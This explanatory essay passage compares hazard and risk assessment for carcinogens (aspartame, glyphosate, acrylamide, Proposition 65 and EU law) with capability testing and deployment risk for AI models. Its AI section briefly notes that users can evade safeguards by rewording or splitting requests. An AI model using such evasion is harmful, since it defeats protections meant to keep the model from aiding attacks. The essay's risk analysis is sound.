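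In a 24-week randomized trial, volunteers took 75 mg of aspartame per kilogram of body weight a day, almost twice JECFA's limit, and methanol did not build up in their blood. The trial was far too short to detect cancer, but it suggests that the body can clear the methanol from aspartame.

JECFA also found no reason for concern that aspartame damages DNA. Such damage would have made a safe limit hard to defend. The committee discounted the studies of oxidative stress because of their design, and because long-term animal studies had not found the tissue damage that prolonged oxidative stress should cause. It found no convincing evidence of harm in animals or people, so it reaffirmed the acceptable daily intake of up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. Its estimates of what people consume did not exceed that limit.

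IARC and JECFA's joint press release, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released*, describes JECFA's job as determining "the probability of a specific type of harm", yet it gives no probability. It states how much aspartame JECFA considers safe, but not how many people in 1,000 might get cancer from drinking a can of diet soda a day. JECFA had a good reason not to estimate this, since it wasn't convinced that aspartame caused any extra cancer.

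### Nine to fourteen cans a day

The best-known figure in the release comes from a short calculation:

1. The limit is 40 mg per kilogram, so an adult who weighs 70 kg can have 40 × 70 = 2,800 mg a day.
2. If a can contains 300 mg of aspartame, 2,800 ÷ 300 is about 9 cans.
3. If a can contains 200 mg, 2,800 ÷ 200 is 14 cans.

The release states three assumptions: the person's weight, the amount in a can, and no aspartame from other foods. The answer depends heavily on the first two.

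| Person | Daily limit | Aspartame in a can | Cans to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 70 kg | 2,800 mg | 300 mg | 9 |
| Adult, 70 kg | 2,800 mg | 200 mg | 14 |
| Adult, 70 kg | 2,800 mg | 30 mg | 93 |
| Child, 20 kg | 800 mg | 300 mg | 2.7 |
| Child, 20 kg | 800 mg | 30 mg | 27 |

The 30 mg figure comes from *Assessment of Aspartame (E951) Occurrence in Selected Foods and Beverages* (Schorb, Gleiss and colleagues, 2023), which analysed official German tests. Diet soft drinks that contained aspartame had an average of 91 mg per litre, or about 30 mg in a 330 ml can. Manufacturers now often mix aspartame with other sweeteners, so the release probably overstated what a typical German can contains. The amount varies a good deal, though, and the drink with the most aspartame in the German data had 970 mg per litre, or about 320 mg a can.

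The rows for the child are more worrying than the release suggests, because the release's example covers only an adult. A small child who drank three cans at 300 mg each would exceed the limit. Exceeding it on one day wouldn't be dangerous, since the limit applies to daily consumption over a lifetime and includes a large safety margin. The United States sets a higher limit of 50 mg per kilogram, which would allow the adult about 12 to 17 of the stronger cans.

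Readers may also have been unsure how to apply the limit. The statistician David Spiegelhalter took the guidance to mean that average people could safely drink up to 14 cans a day. Francesco Branca, WHO's head of nutrition, advised "a bit of moderation". Few people drink even nine cans a day, so if the limit is right, most people don't need to cut down because of cancer.

### A disagreement that dose doesn't settle

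The people in IARC's key studies drank ordinary amounts of aspartame, and the EPIC result was for each extra drink a week. An adult who drinks one can a day with 300 mg in it takes in about 4 mg per kilogram of body weight, a tenth of JECFA's limit. Neither committee found that aspartame may cause cancer only at doses nobody drinks, so that claim doesn't reconcile their results.

If the association in EPIC is causal, people well below the limit are getting liver cancer from aspartame, and the limit is too high. If it isn't causal, the studies of people give little reason to suspect aspartame at any dose. JECFA could keep the limit only because it also made a judgment about the evidence of cancer:

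| Evidence | IARC | JECFA |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in humans | Limited: a credible association with liver cancer | Not convincing |
| Cancer in animals | Limited, though a minority thought it sufficient | No concern |
| Mechanism | Limited | No concern about DNA damage, and weak studies of oxidative stress |

Part of this difference is vocabulary. The release describes the human evidence typical of Group 2B as "limited, but not convincing", so IARC might accept JECFA's phrase. IARC also has a grade for evidence that is credible but unproven, while JECFA had to decide whether the evidence justified changing a limit.

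But the committees also read the same studies differently. IARC saw consistent results for liver cancer, whereas JECFA found no consistent association with any type of cancer. They also disagreed about *reverse causation*, here the possibility that early illness changed what people drank. IARC thought this was unlikely to explain the whole association, because participants didn't have cancer when the studies began. JECFA said it couldn't rule it out. JECFA's doubts about consistency look well founded, given how much of the evidence comes from subgroups. IARC's grade is still defensible, because "limited" is a low standard and EPIC's result is hard to dismiss entirely.

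The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further and rejected the classification. In a statement reproduced by the website Food Politics, it said that the label "does not mean that aspartame is actually linked to cancer". FDA scientists had found "significant shortcomings" in the studies. Food Safety Magazine's *WHO confirms aspartame as possible carcinogen but acceptable daily intake remains unchanged* lists these shortcomings as problems of design, conduct, reporting and interpretation.

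IARC agrees that the studies have shortcomings, which is why it graded their evidence as limited. To show that the classification was wrong under IARC's rules, the FDA would have to argue that the association with liver cancer isn't credible. The FDA also says that its scientists reviewed the information in 2021. Two of the three liver cancer studies came out in 2022, so that review can't have covered the published versions, although the FDA may have looked at them later.

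European regulators mostly agreed with JECFA on aspartame's safety. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland noted in *Aspartame* (2023) that JECFA's findings matched EFSA's 2013 assessment. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to IARC and JEFCA summary on aspartame*, Robin May, chief scientific adviser to the UK's Food Standards Agency, said the report supported the agency's view but welcomed the call for better studies. The later publications discussed here, IARC's full volume (2024) and Drewnowski and Fulgoni's critique (2025), contain no new results on liver cancer, so the dispute over it is largely unchanged.

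### How people received the news

Many reporters covered the release as a disagreement among experts. The trade website FoodNavigator-USA titled its 2023 article *A house divided*. Live Science's headline, *No, aspartame is not a 'possible carcinogen,' FDA says*, was wrong in one sense, because IARC had just put aspartame in the group with that name. Health Policy Watch's headline, *Aspartame Linked to Liver Cancer but Evidence ‘Limited’*, included both the cancer and the grade of the evidence.

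None of these headlines compares aspartame to cigarettes, as some headlines did with processed meat in 2015. That is mostly because aspartame, unlike processed meat, isn't in Group 1 with tobacco, and has little to do with the joint release.

Trade associations made the opposite mistake. The sweetener association pointed out that Group 2B also includes pickled vegetables such as kimchi. The soft-drink association claimed that IARC had "conceded" that aspartame is no more of a hazard than aloe vera, but IARC had made no such concession. Both associations could have relied on the risk assessment alone, but they still treated the group as a scale of danger when it suited them.

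There is little evidence of how the public responded to the classification. A study by Gesualdo, reported in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in food safety on social media* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), found that Google searches for aspartame rose significantly afterwards and that the topic stayed popular on TikTok, where misinformation about it was widespread. The rise in searches shows that people were curious or worried, but they may still have understood the classification.

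Chen and colleagues analysed 1,863 posts about sweeteners on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, from May 2023 to April 2024. News media wrote 46% of the posts, influencers 31%, and health professionals and medical institutions 23%. The most common way of presenting uncertainty, used in 38% of posts, was to put numbers on the risk or give a safe threshold, as JECFA's limit does. These posts got fewer likes and shares, unless they also told a personal story or recommended something to do.

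This suggests that a safe limit doesn't spread widely by itself, and that "a child should have no more than two cans a day" might spread further than "40 mg per kilogram". But likes and shares don't measure understanding. The posts also don't isolate the effect of the joint release, because WHO advised against using sweeteners for weight control in May 2023, during the same period. The sample left out ordinary users, whose posts would have been the best evidence of how the public interpreted the news.

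The paper accidentally illustrates the problem. It states that WHO announced on 14 July that aspartame could be carcinogenic, but that sentence omits that JECFA reaffirmed the limit the same day. If researchers who study communication about aspartame can remember only the hazard, many other readers probably did too.

None of this shows whether people drank less diet soda. The American intake data that Drewnowski and Fulgoni used come from 2011 to 2018, before the announcement, and the Weibo study counted likes and shares. Because of the leak, the classification was in the news for a while without the new risk assessment. A polling company could have asked the same people about aspartame in early July and again after the 14th to learn whether the risk assessment changed what they understood.

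## What laws and courts do with a hazard classification

IARC makes no recommendations on regulation, but some laws attach consequences to its classifications. California adds chemicals that IARC lists as carcinogens to a state list, and businesses must warn the people they expose to those chemicals. The European Union has its own cancer categories and refuses to approve most pesticide ingredients in the higher categories.

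Boobis and colleagues blame IARC's procedures for encouraging governments to go straight from identifying a hazard to restricting it. Both laws do impose duties before any official has estimated the risk, but voters and legislators chose this deliberately and gave reasons. The confusion between hazard and risk arises later, mainly in the wording of warnings.

### California's Proposition 65

California voters passed Proposition 65 as a ballot initiative in November 1986. Its drafters wrote in the opening section that state agencies had failed to protect people adequately from hazardous chemicals, and they declared a right to be informed about exposure to chemicals that cause cancer. The federal appeals court for the western states sets out how the law works in the Ninth Circuit's *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023):

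1. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) must list any substance that IARC lists as a human or animal carcinogen. This duty is "ministerial", meaning that OEHHA has no discretion to disagree with IARC.
2. Twelve months after the listing, any business with at least ten employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes anyone in California to the substance.
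3. A business is exempt if it can prove that the exposure poses "no significant risk". This means that lifetime exposure at that level would give cancer to no more than 1 person in 100,000.

OEHHA at first listed only chemicals that studies of people had linked to cancer. A few years later, a state appeals court ruled that the list must also include chemicals known only from animal studies to cause cancer.

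The exemption depends on dose. Suppose an ingredient's risk rises in proportion to dose, and 10 micrograms a day for life gives cancer to 1 person in 10,000. The exempt level is then 1 microgram a day. A snack with half a microgram needs no warning, but one with 2 micrograms does, although the ingredient is the same hazard in both.

So the complaint that such laws require warnings regardless of exposure isn't quite true of Proposition 65. But the burden of proof is on the business, which must either rely on a level OEHHA has calculated or hire experts to defend its own. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. Private citizens can also sue and keep a quarter of the penalty. If a private suit seems to the Attorney General to have no merit, the Attorney General must tell the person bringing it but can't stop it.

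This gives companies a reason to warn even when the risk is below the limit. If a new label costs $5,000 and defending a lawsuit costs $100,000, a company that ignores lost sales expects to save money by printing the label whenever it thinks the chance of a suit is above 5%. Shoppers then see the same warning on products above and below the limit, and they can't tell them apart because the standard wording names the chemical but not the dose.

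### The European categories and the pesticide rule

The EU classifies carcinogens under its 2008 regulation on classification, labelling and packaging:

| Category | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Known human carcinogen | Mostly from people |
| 1B | Presumed human carcinogen | Mostly from animals |
| 2 | Suspected human carcinogen | Similar, but less convincing |

As Doe and colleagues point out, the EU's categories rank the strength of the evidence, as IARC's groups do. But the two schemes treat animal studies differently. If a chemical causes malignant tumours in two species and there is no useful evidence from people or about how it might cause cancer, IARC puts it in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". The EU would usually put it in 1B, one of its upper categories.

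The difference matters for pesticides. Under Regulation 1107/2009, the EU does not approve an active substance classified as a category 1A or 1B carcinogen, with two narrow exceptions. One applies if human exposure is negligible, for instance because the product is used in a closed system and leaves almost no residue in food. The other allows approval for up to five years if nothing else can contain a serious danger to plant health, but it excludes all 1A carcinogens and any 1B carcinogen without a safe threshold.

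Potency doesn't affect the ban. Suppose one weedkiller causes malignant tumours in rats at 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and another only at 500. Both would normally be classified in category 1B, and the EU would refuse both. Nobody would have to estimate the risk to farmers or shoppers unless the manufacturer claimed an exception.

The legislators based the regulation on the precautionary principle, which an EU parliamentary review describes as avoiding harm "in situations of scientific uncertainty". Michael Warhurst, head of the campaign group CHEM Trust, argued that it is better to eliminate exposure to substances with undesirable properties, where possible, than to set allowable levels. Jack de Bruijn of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) said that hazard classification had given people and workers "a lot of protection" over many years. Food Packaging Forum quotes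 both men, but neither quotation includes an estimate of how many cancers the rules have prevented.

Doe and colleagues accept that precaution made sense when scientists knew little about how chemicals cause cancer or at what doses. They think it makes less sense now that researchers can often measure the dose-response curve. For well-studied chemicals, this is a reasonable objection to the policy, but it doesn't show that legislators misunderstood the policy.

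The EU's treatment of endocrine disruptors, chemicals that cause harm by interfering with hormones, is evidence that its officials understood the difference between hazard and risk. The EU also bars pesticides in this class, on the ground that a safe level may not exist. The scientific committee of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU, concluded that safe thresholds do exist and recommended risk assessment. EU officials sometimes use the terms loosely, and the parliamentary review even defines a hazard as a "situation or risk", but they had heard this advice when the EU kept its rule.

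### Why IARC and the regulators disagree about glyphosate

Glyphosate is the best-known active ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup. Companies have sold it since 1974, and farmers now use it more than any other herbicide. In March 2015 an IARC Working Group of 17 scientists put it in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans". They found limited evidence that it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma in humans, sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, and strong evidence that it damages DNA and causes oxidative stress.

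Regulators soon reached what looked like the opposite conclusion, but they were not all answering the same question:

| Body | Conclusion | Question |
|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Hazard |
| EFSA, 2015 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard | Hazard |
| WHO/FAO pesticide-residue panel, 2016 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk through the diet | Risk |
| ECHA, 2017 | Evidence does not justify any cancer category | Hazard |
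| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2019 | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans | Hazard |

The WHO/FAO panel that assesses pesticide residues in food couldn't rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but it judged that people get far too little from their diet for this to matter. Its conclusion about risk is compatible with IARC's conclusion about hazard.

IARC, EFSA, ECHA and the EPA all judged the hazard, so the distinction between hazard and risk can't explain why they disagree. According to the Ninth Circuit's summary, the EPA said in 2018 that it disagreed with IARC because IARC had considered only some of the relevant studies and had included tests for DNA damage in worms, fish and reptiles. The EPA also objected that IARC had no external peer review, took no public comments and explained its conclusions poorly.

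The choice of studies could easily make a difference, since the EPA also sees unpublished company studies that IARC can't use. Suppose 8 of 12 public studies of a chemical find DNA damage, but only 1 of 30 unpublished company studies does. IARC would see damage in 67% of the studies, while a regulator that counted all 42 would see it in 21%. Which figure is more informative depends on the quality of the company studies, which outsiders can't check if the studies stay confidential.

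The experts also interpreted some of the same studies differently. IARC gave weight to rare tumours in mice, while European regulators discounted them, partly because the tumours appeared mainly at very high doses. Dose can therefore influence even a judgment about hazard. IARC also considered studies of commercial weedkillers that contain glyphosate, while EFSA assessed glyphosate alone. If another ingredient in those weedkillers damages DNA, both agencies could be right about what they assessed.

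Most regulators side with the EPA. The Ninth Circuit lists those of the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Their agreement is considerable support, but pesticide regulators rely on many of the same company studies. In 2022 another panel of Ninth Circuit judges reviewed whether substantial evidence supported the EPA's view on cancer, which the agency had reaffirmed in a 2020 decision, and set aside that part of the decision. The EPA kept its conclusion and said it would explain it better.

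IARC's classification of glyphosate did not lead to a European ban. ECHA did not place glyphosate in any cancer category, so the pesticide rule never applied, and in 2023 the EU renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years.

In California, IARC's classification automatically required OEHHA to list glyphosate as "known to the state to cause cancer", which it did in July 2017. OEHHA had twice evaluated glyphosate in drinking water and both times found it unlikely to be a cancer hazard. This case is the clearest support for the critics in the dispute, because the state's own scientists could not act on their assessment.

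### Five versions of one warning

Farm groups and Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, sued to stop the warnings. They argued that California was violating their First Amendment right to free speech by forcing them to state something they believed was false. A federal judge blocked the warning requirement in February 2018, just over four months before it was due to take effect, and made the order permanent in 2020.

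US courts readily let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. For anything else, a government must show that the requirement directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary. California tried several wordings to meet the easier test:

| Version | What it told readers | Main reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Glyphosate is "known" to California to cause cancer | People would think that scientists agree |
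| Option 1 | California law lists it as causing cancer | Much the same message |
| Option 2 | IARC found a cancer hazard, but the EPA tentatively found none | Makes the evidence look evenly split, or worse |
| Option 3 | California "knows" it causes cancer because of IARC, which found limited evidence in humans, but the EPA disagrees | Still uses "known" and favours one side |
| OEHHA, 2022 | IARC and the EPA disagree, and potential risk depends on exposure | Still suggests that glyphosate is unsafe, and uses "risk" |

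The trial judge had suggested wording similar to Option 2 at an early hearing, which would have explained the dispute to shoppers. The Attorney General rejected it because it would "dilute" the warning, then proposed something like it after he lost.

In November 2023 the Ninth Circuit upheld the ban on the warnings by two votes to one. The majority held that a warning could be misleading as a whole even if each sentence in it was true. It also held that the state could publicize its view of glyphosate on its website or in advertisements, without making the sellers do it.

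The ruling on the 2022 version shows how hard it is to write an acceptable warning. This version stated that the level and duration of exposure affected readers' "potential risk", much as advocates of better communication would want. The majority found the word "risk" misleading because no agency had concluded that glyphosate posed a cancer risk. That seems too strict, since the sentence was about what risk depends on, but an anxious shopper could well read "your potential risk" as confirmation that a risk exists.

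The majority defined a hazard as something capable of causing cancer at "some theoretical level of exposure". This understates IARC's human evidence, which came from people who had used the herbicide in ordinary work. The majority also wrote that Proposition 65 exists to inform consumers of "risks, not hazards". The exemption for small risks supports that reading. But if that reading is right, California lists chemicals by hazard and writes its warnings to inform consumers of risk, and readers can't tell this from the words "known to cause cancer".

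Judge Mary Schroeder dissented, describing the 2022 warning as five factually accurate sentences and wanting the trial court to consider it first. She and several outside groups also worried that companies could manufacture a scientific controversy to avoid giving a warning. The majority saw some validity in this concern but did not think anyone had manufactured this controversy.

IARC's classification of mobile-phone radiation led to a similar ruling. San Francisco required phone sellers to hand out a factsheet stating that the World Health Organization had classified the radiation as a "possible carcinogen". The statement was true, but a trial judge found in 2011 that the factsheet left the impression that phones were dangerous, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2012. The Ninth Circuit later allowed a notice in Berkeley that mostly repeated information federal regulators already required.

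### Roundup in front of juries

People with cancer also sued Monsanto for damages because Roundup's label carried no cancer warning. According to the Washington Examiner, these suits began after IARC's classification. In 2019 a jury found Monsanto liable to Edwin Hardeman, who had non-Hodgkin lymphoma. *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling*, a Capital Press article, reports that the judgment was $25 million. The Ninth Circuit upheld it, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in June 2022.

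The Associated Press (2026) reported that other awards ran to billions of dollars. Legal Newsline's *SCOTUS takes closer look at Roundup suits; Bayer encouraged* cites a law firm's estimate that Monsanto had settled nearly 100,000 claims by mid-2025 and that about 67,000 remained. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, said it had won 17 of its last 25 trials.

A jury in such a case has to decide whether Roundup caused one person's cancer, which IARC doesn't address. Suppose that people who use a weedkiller get a certain cancer 1.4 times as often as everyone else, and that the weedkiller is the reason. Then 0.4 of every 1.4 cases among users are extra, so the chance that the weedkiller caused any one user's cancer is about 29%. The classification can help a plaintiff show that the weedkiller could cause cancer, but not that it caused the plaintiff's own.

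If juries had treated "probably carcinogenic" as proof, Monsanto would have lost nearly every trial. Bayer chose which trials to count, but its count still suggests that many jurors weighed other evidence. These verdicts are weak support for the claim that a classification leads directly to punishment, though tens of thousands of claims are very expensive for a company whatever juries decide.

### Monsanto v. Durnell

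John Durnell sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019, alleging that about 20 years of using Roundup had caused his non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The jury accepted his failure-to-warn claim and awarded him $1.25 million, according to Hjelmaas in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Monsanto appealed, arguing that federal law barred the claim.

FIFRA, the federal pesticide law, bars states from imposing label requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. Courts had disagreed about whether this rules out claims like Durnell's. Federal appeals courts for the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits and state courts in California and Oregon had found that it doesn't, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026). In 2022 the federal government told the Supreme Court that states could require warnings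 about long-term risks such as cancer, but in Durnell's case it supported Monsanto.

On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026) sets out Justice Brett Kavanaugh's reasoning for the majority:

1. A state-law duty to warn counts as a label requirement.
2. The EPA had repeatedly approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto had to use the approved label.
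3. Durnell's claim would have required a cancer warning, so it was additional to and different from the federal requirement.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought Missouri was enforcing the same duty as federal law, which forbids selling a pesticide without the warnings needed to protect health. In her view, EPA approval didn't prove that a label met this standard. The EPA had once fined Monsanto for selling Roundup without a warning that the container could leak, even though the company had used the approved label.

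The dissenters have a point about new evidence, because the EPA may go 15 years between full reviews of a pesticide. The majority answered that manufacturers must report new safety information and that the EPA can demand more data at any time. That system depends on the EPA acting promptly, and the ruling removes the pressure that lawsuits put on companies in the meantime.

The Court decided that the EPA, not a state jury, determines what goes on the label. It did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, or whether IARC or the EPA had judged the hazard correctly. FIFRA requires the EPA to consider "unreasonable risk" and weigh a pesticide's costs against its benefits, so the ruling in effect puts an agency that assesses risk in charge of the warning.

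The decision probably ends most of the remaining failure-to-warn suits over Roundup. But states can still restrict or ban a pesticide, and the Court didn't address claims that aren't about labelling, as the National Law Review's *SCOTUS* notes. So a state legislature could ban glyphosate because of IARC's classification, even though a jury can no longer hold Monsanto liable for leaving a cancer warning off the label.

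### Acrylamide in food

The dispute over acrylamide was more about exposure. California listed acrylamide, an industrial chemical, in 1990 based on findings by IARC and the EPA. In 2002 researchers discovered that it also forms when people fry, roast or bake foods such as potatoes, bread and coffee beans. California had compiled its list partly with factories in mind, but the list now also applied to foods such as French fries.

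OEHHA considered, but never adopted, an exemption for chemicals that form naturally during cooking. It considered the exemption because warnings might discourage people from eating foods they need for a balanced diet and might lead them to ignore warnings altogether.

A business group sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge in the Eastern District of California permanently blocked the warnings for acrylamide in food. *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025) explains that IARC, the EPA and the US National Toxicology Program all consider acrylamide a cancer hazard, mainly because of animal studies and evidence about how it acts in the body. IARC put it in Group 2A in 1994, when it judged the evidence in humans inadequate.

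The evidence on diet was much less clear. An epidemiologist working for the business group reviewed 62 studies of people and found none showing that acrylamide in food raised the risk of cancer. The National Cancer Institute also found no consistent evidence of a link. California's medical expert replied that such studies are generally poor at detecting cancer from acrylamide. That is plausible, since almost everyone eats some and researchers have few unexposed people for comparison. She also cited a WHO/FAO committee that had considered actual exposure and concluded that the amounts in food were a health concern.

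The judge held that the warnings were misleading and controversial because they presented acrylamide in food as a human carcinogen while scientists were still debating whether it was one. The main agencies agreed about acrylamide's hazard, though they had disagreed about glyphosate's. A warning that acrylamide "causes cancer in animals at high doses, and scientists don't know whether the amount in food does" would have been closer to the evidence, but a court might well not have allowed it after the glyphosate rulings.

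Federal courts have now blocked Proposition 65 cancer warnings for four chemicals. Two of them are titanium dioxide and diethanolamine (DEA), both in cosmetics, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026). The DEA case is weaker evidence of how judges think, because it ended in a judgment that both sides agreed to (a "stipulated" judgment, according to National Law Review).

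### Confusion or choice

The critics claim that governments skip risk assessment and that IARC's scheme leads them to do so. The European pesticide rule supports only the first claim. It lets officials refuse a substance in category 1A or 1B without estimating its risk, but the categories are the EU's, and the rule would work the same way without IARC.

Proposition 65 is better evidence for the second claim, because California wrote IARC's list into law and gave its own scientists no say. It is weaker evidence for the first, because voters included a limit based on risk, though they left businesses to prove that they were below it. Voters evidently understood that dose matters and decided that any uncertainty should count against sellers. But California did confuse people by telling them that a chemical was "known" to cause cancer without mentioning the dose or how strong the evidence was.

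Some governments may understand the difference between hazard and risk and exploit it. Doe and colleagues cite an argument by the risk researcher Ragnar Lofstedt that countries use hazard-based laws to ban chemicals that don't matter to their economies, and risk-based laws to keep the ones that do.

Replacing IARC's groups with measures of potency would therefore change less than the critics hope. The EU could carry on as before. In California, a weak carcinogen would still count as a carcinogen, so OEHHA would presumably still have to list it unless the state changed its law. California could address the problem more directly by requiring OEHHA to calculate each chemical's exempt level before the duty to warn begins. Businesses would then know which products needed a warning, and shoppers would have more reason to take the warnings seriously.

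## AI capability as hazard and deployment as exposure

Companies that build advanced AI also have to decide whether to act on a hazard or wait for an estimate of the risk. Before releasing a model, they can test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or explaining how to make a biological weapon. The tests don't show how much harm the model will cause, because that also depends on who can use it, what it can control and how well its safeguards work. Some company policies and laws are based on what a model can do, while others are based on the risk in a particular use.

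### The terms side by side

The table matches IARC's terms with their nearest equivalents for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, like those behind chatbots.

| Cancer | AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, such as a chemical | Model | A developer can make a model more capable after its first training |
| Hazard: the agent can cause cancer | Dangerous capability: the model can do serious harm or help someone do it | Many dangerous capabilities are also useful |
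| Potency | Level of capability | There is no common unit like milligrams per kilogram |
| Exposure | Access, users and permissions | The person harmed is often not the user |
| Protective measures, such as ventilation | Safeguards, such as filters and monitoring | People deliberately try to get around safeguards |
| Added risk | Uplift: how much the model improves a person's success at a task | Success at a task is not yet harm |

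Published work on AI risk supports parts of this parallel. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) lists capability as a top-level category of AI hazard. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on the draft of the EU's AI law, recommends a definition under which the probability of harm depends on exposure to a hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm.

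Exposure is the part of the analogy that fits AI least well. A carcinogen may cause cancer in the person who breathes it in, but a person who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers harms the patients. One more hostile user may therefore add more to the risk of such attacks than a million more ordinary users.

For AI agents, meaning software that acts on its own to pursue a goal, exposure also includes what the agent is permitted to do. The same model can draft a bank transfer for someone to approve, or it can send the money itself. Exposure can also begin before release. A company's staff may use a model internally for months, and an agent with internet access can affect outsiders during a test.

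An AI model's hazard can also change, unlike a chemical's. When IARC moved atrazine up to Group 2A, only the evidence had changed. An AI model that fails a hacking test in March may pass it in June because someone has given it better tools or more computing time for each answer, so the March result could be out of date even if it was correct.

### How AI researchers define hazard and risk

The closest thing AI has to a standard reference is a review by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. Its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines a hazard as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm" and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm.

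The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had slightly longer definitions of hazard and risk. It listed social disruption and environmental damage among the possible harms, and limited risk to harm from the development, deployment or use of AI. The new edition leaves out these details but keeps the distinction between the two terms.

Read strictly, neither edition's definition makes a capability a hazard, because a capability is not an event or an activity. A cyberattack would be a hazard, and the ability to carry one out would make that hazard possible. IARC instead defines the agent itself as the hazard, so the equivalent for AI would be the model.

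Other authors use the word in still other ways:

- Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines hazards as conditions that can result in a system causing harm.
- *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) treats hazards as one type of "risk source", alongside threats.
- *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats "hazard" and "risk source" as essentially the same idea.
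- Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a model's capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a "hazardous event".

Khlaaf complains that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. She illustrates the difference with a language model whose biased text harms some groups more than others. The biased text is the hazard. To describe the risk, she adds a severity ("critical", because people could be injured) and a likelihood (between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10).

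There is much more agreement about risk. The EU's AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies to AI an international product safety standard that uses the same definition. Severity matters more here than for IARC, because harm from AI can be anything from a wrong train time to mass deaths, and a probability means little unless the harm is specified.

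### One model, three deployments

A developer might have a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer could give it without filters to 1,000 vetted security specialists, so that they can find and fix flaws. It could offer the model to 50 million members of the public, with filters that block 99% of attempts to misuse it. Or it could publish the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, which would let anyone run a copy and remove the safeguards.

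Suppose that 1 in 100,000 members of the public wants to carry out a serious cyberattack, and that vetting reduces this to 1 in 10 million among the specialists.

Suppose also that the model's uplift is 10%, meaning that each would-be attacker who gets full use of it is 10% more likely to carry out a serious attack that year than they would be with other tools.

| Deployment | Would-be attackers | Share who get past safeguards | Extra serious attacks a year |
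|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 vetted specialists, no filters | 0.0001 | All | 0.00001 |
| 50 million users, with filters | 500 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 |
| 50 million users, safeguards removed | 500 | All | 50 |

The capability is the same in all three rows, but the risk in the last row is five million times the risk in the first. The version without filters poses far less risk than the filtered one because so few people can use it.

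These figures depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. If criminals took over ten of the specialists' accounts, the restricted version would lead to about one extra attack a year, twice as many as the public one. If the public version's filters stopped 90% of attempts instead of 99%, its total would rise from 0.5 to 5 attacks a year. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get past safeguards by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps, so a developer can't assume a filter will keep working as well as it did in tests.

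### When doubt raises the level

IARC's groups rank how certain the evidence is. The levels that AI developers use rank roughly how bad the harm could be. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has two in its Preparedness Framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarize it:

| Level | What the model could do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Amplify existing pathways to severe harm | Safeguards and security controls |
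| Critical | Introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | A halt to further development until safeguards and security meet a stricter standard |

These levels are more like the potency bands that Doe and colleagues proposed for carcinogens than like IARC's groups. Like those bands, they are limited because they do not include exposure, so all three deployments of the invented model would start at the same level.

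Developers sometimes assign a model to a level without being sure it belongs there. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. "Cannot rule out" describes the evidence, but the companies applied safeguards meant for a particular severity of harm. A reader who sees only the level can't tell whether testers demonstrated the capability or only failed to rule it out.

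Suppose ten models each have a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, so that on average one of them has it. If their developers treat all ten as "High", a newspaper could report that there are ten highly dangerous models. The precaution may still be worthwhile. If safeguards cost $1 million per model, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $50 million of harm on average, each $1 million spent prevents an expected $5 million of harm.

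IARC and AI developers treat missing evidence in opposite ways. An agent with hardly any studies goes into Group 3, while an AI model with inconclusive tests may get a higher level. The AI approach makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it leaves developers having to prove absence, which is very hard and is why IARC abolished Group 4. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk isn't necessarily low just because testers find no dangerous behaviour. As models improve, inconclusive results could become normal.

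Developers could avoid some of this confusion by publishing two ratings, one for how bad the harm would be and one for how good the evidence is. For example, they could rate a model "High if the capability is real, on limited evidence". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already separates the two in a figure titled "Evidence and severity differ across key frontier AI risks".

### Acting on capability

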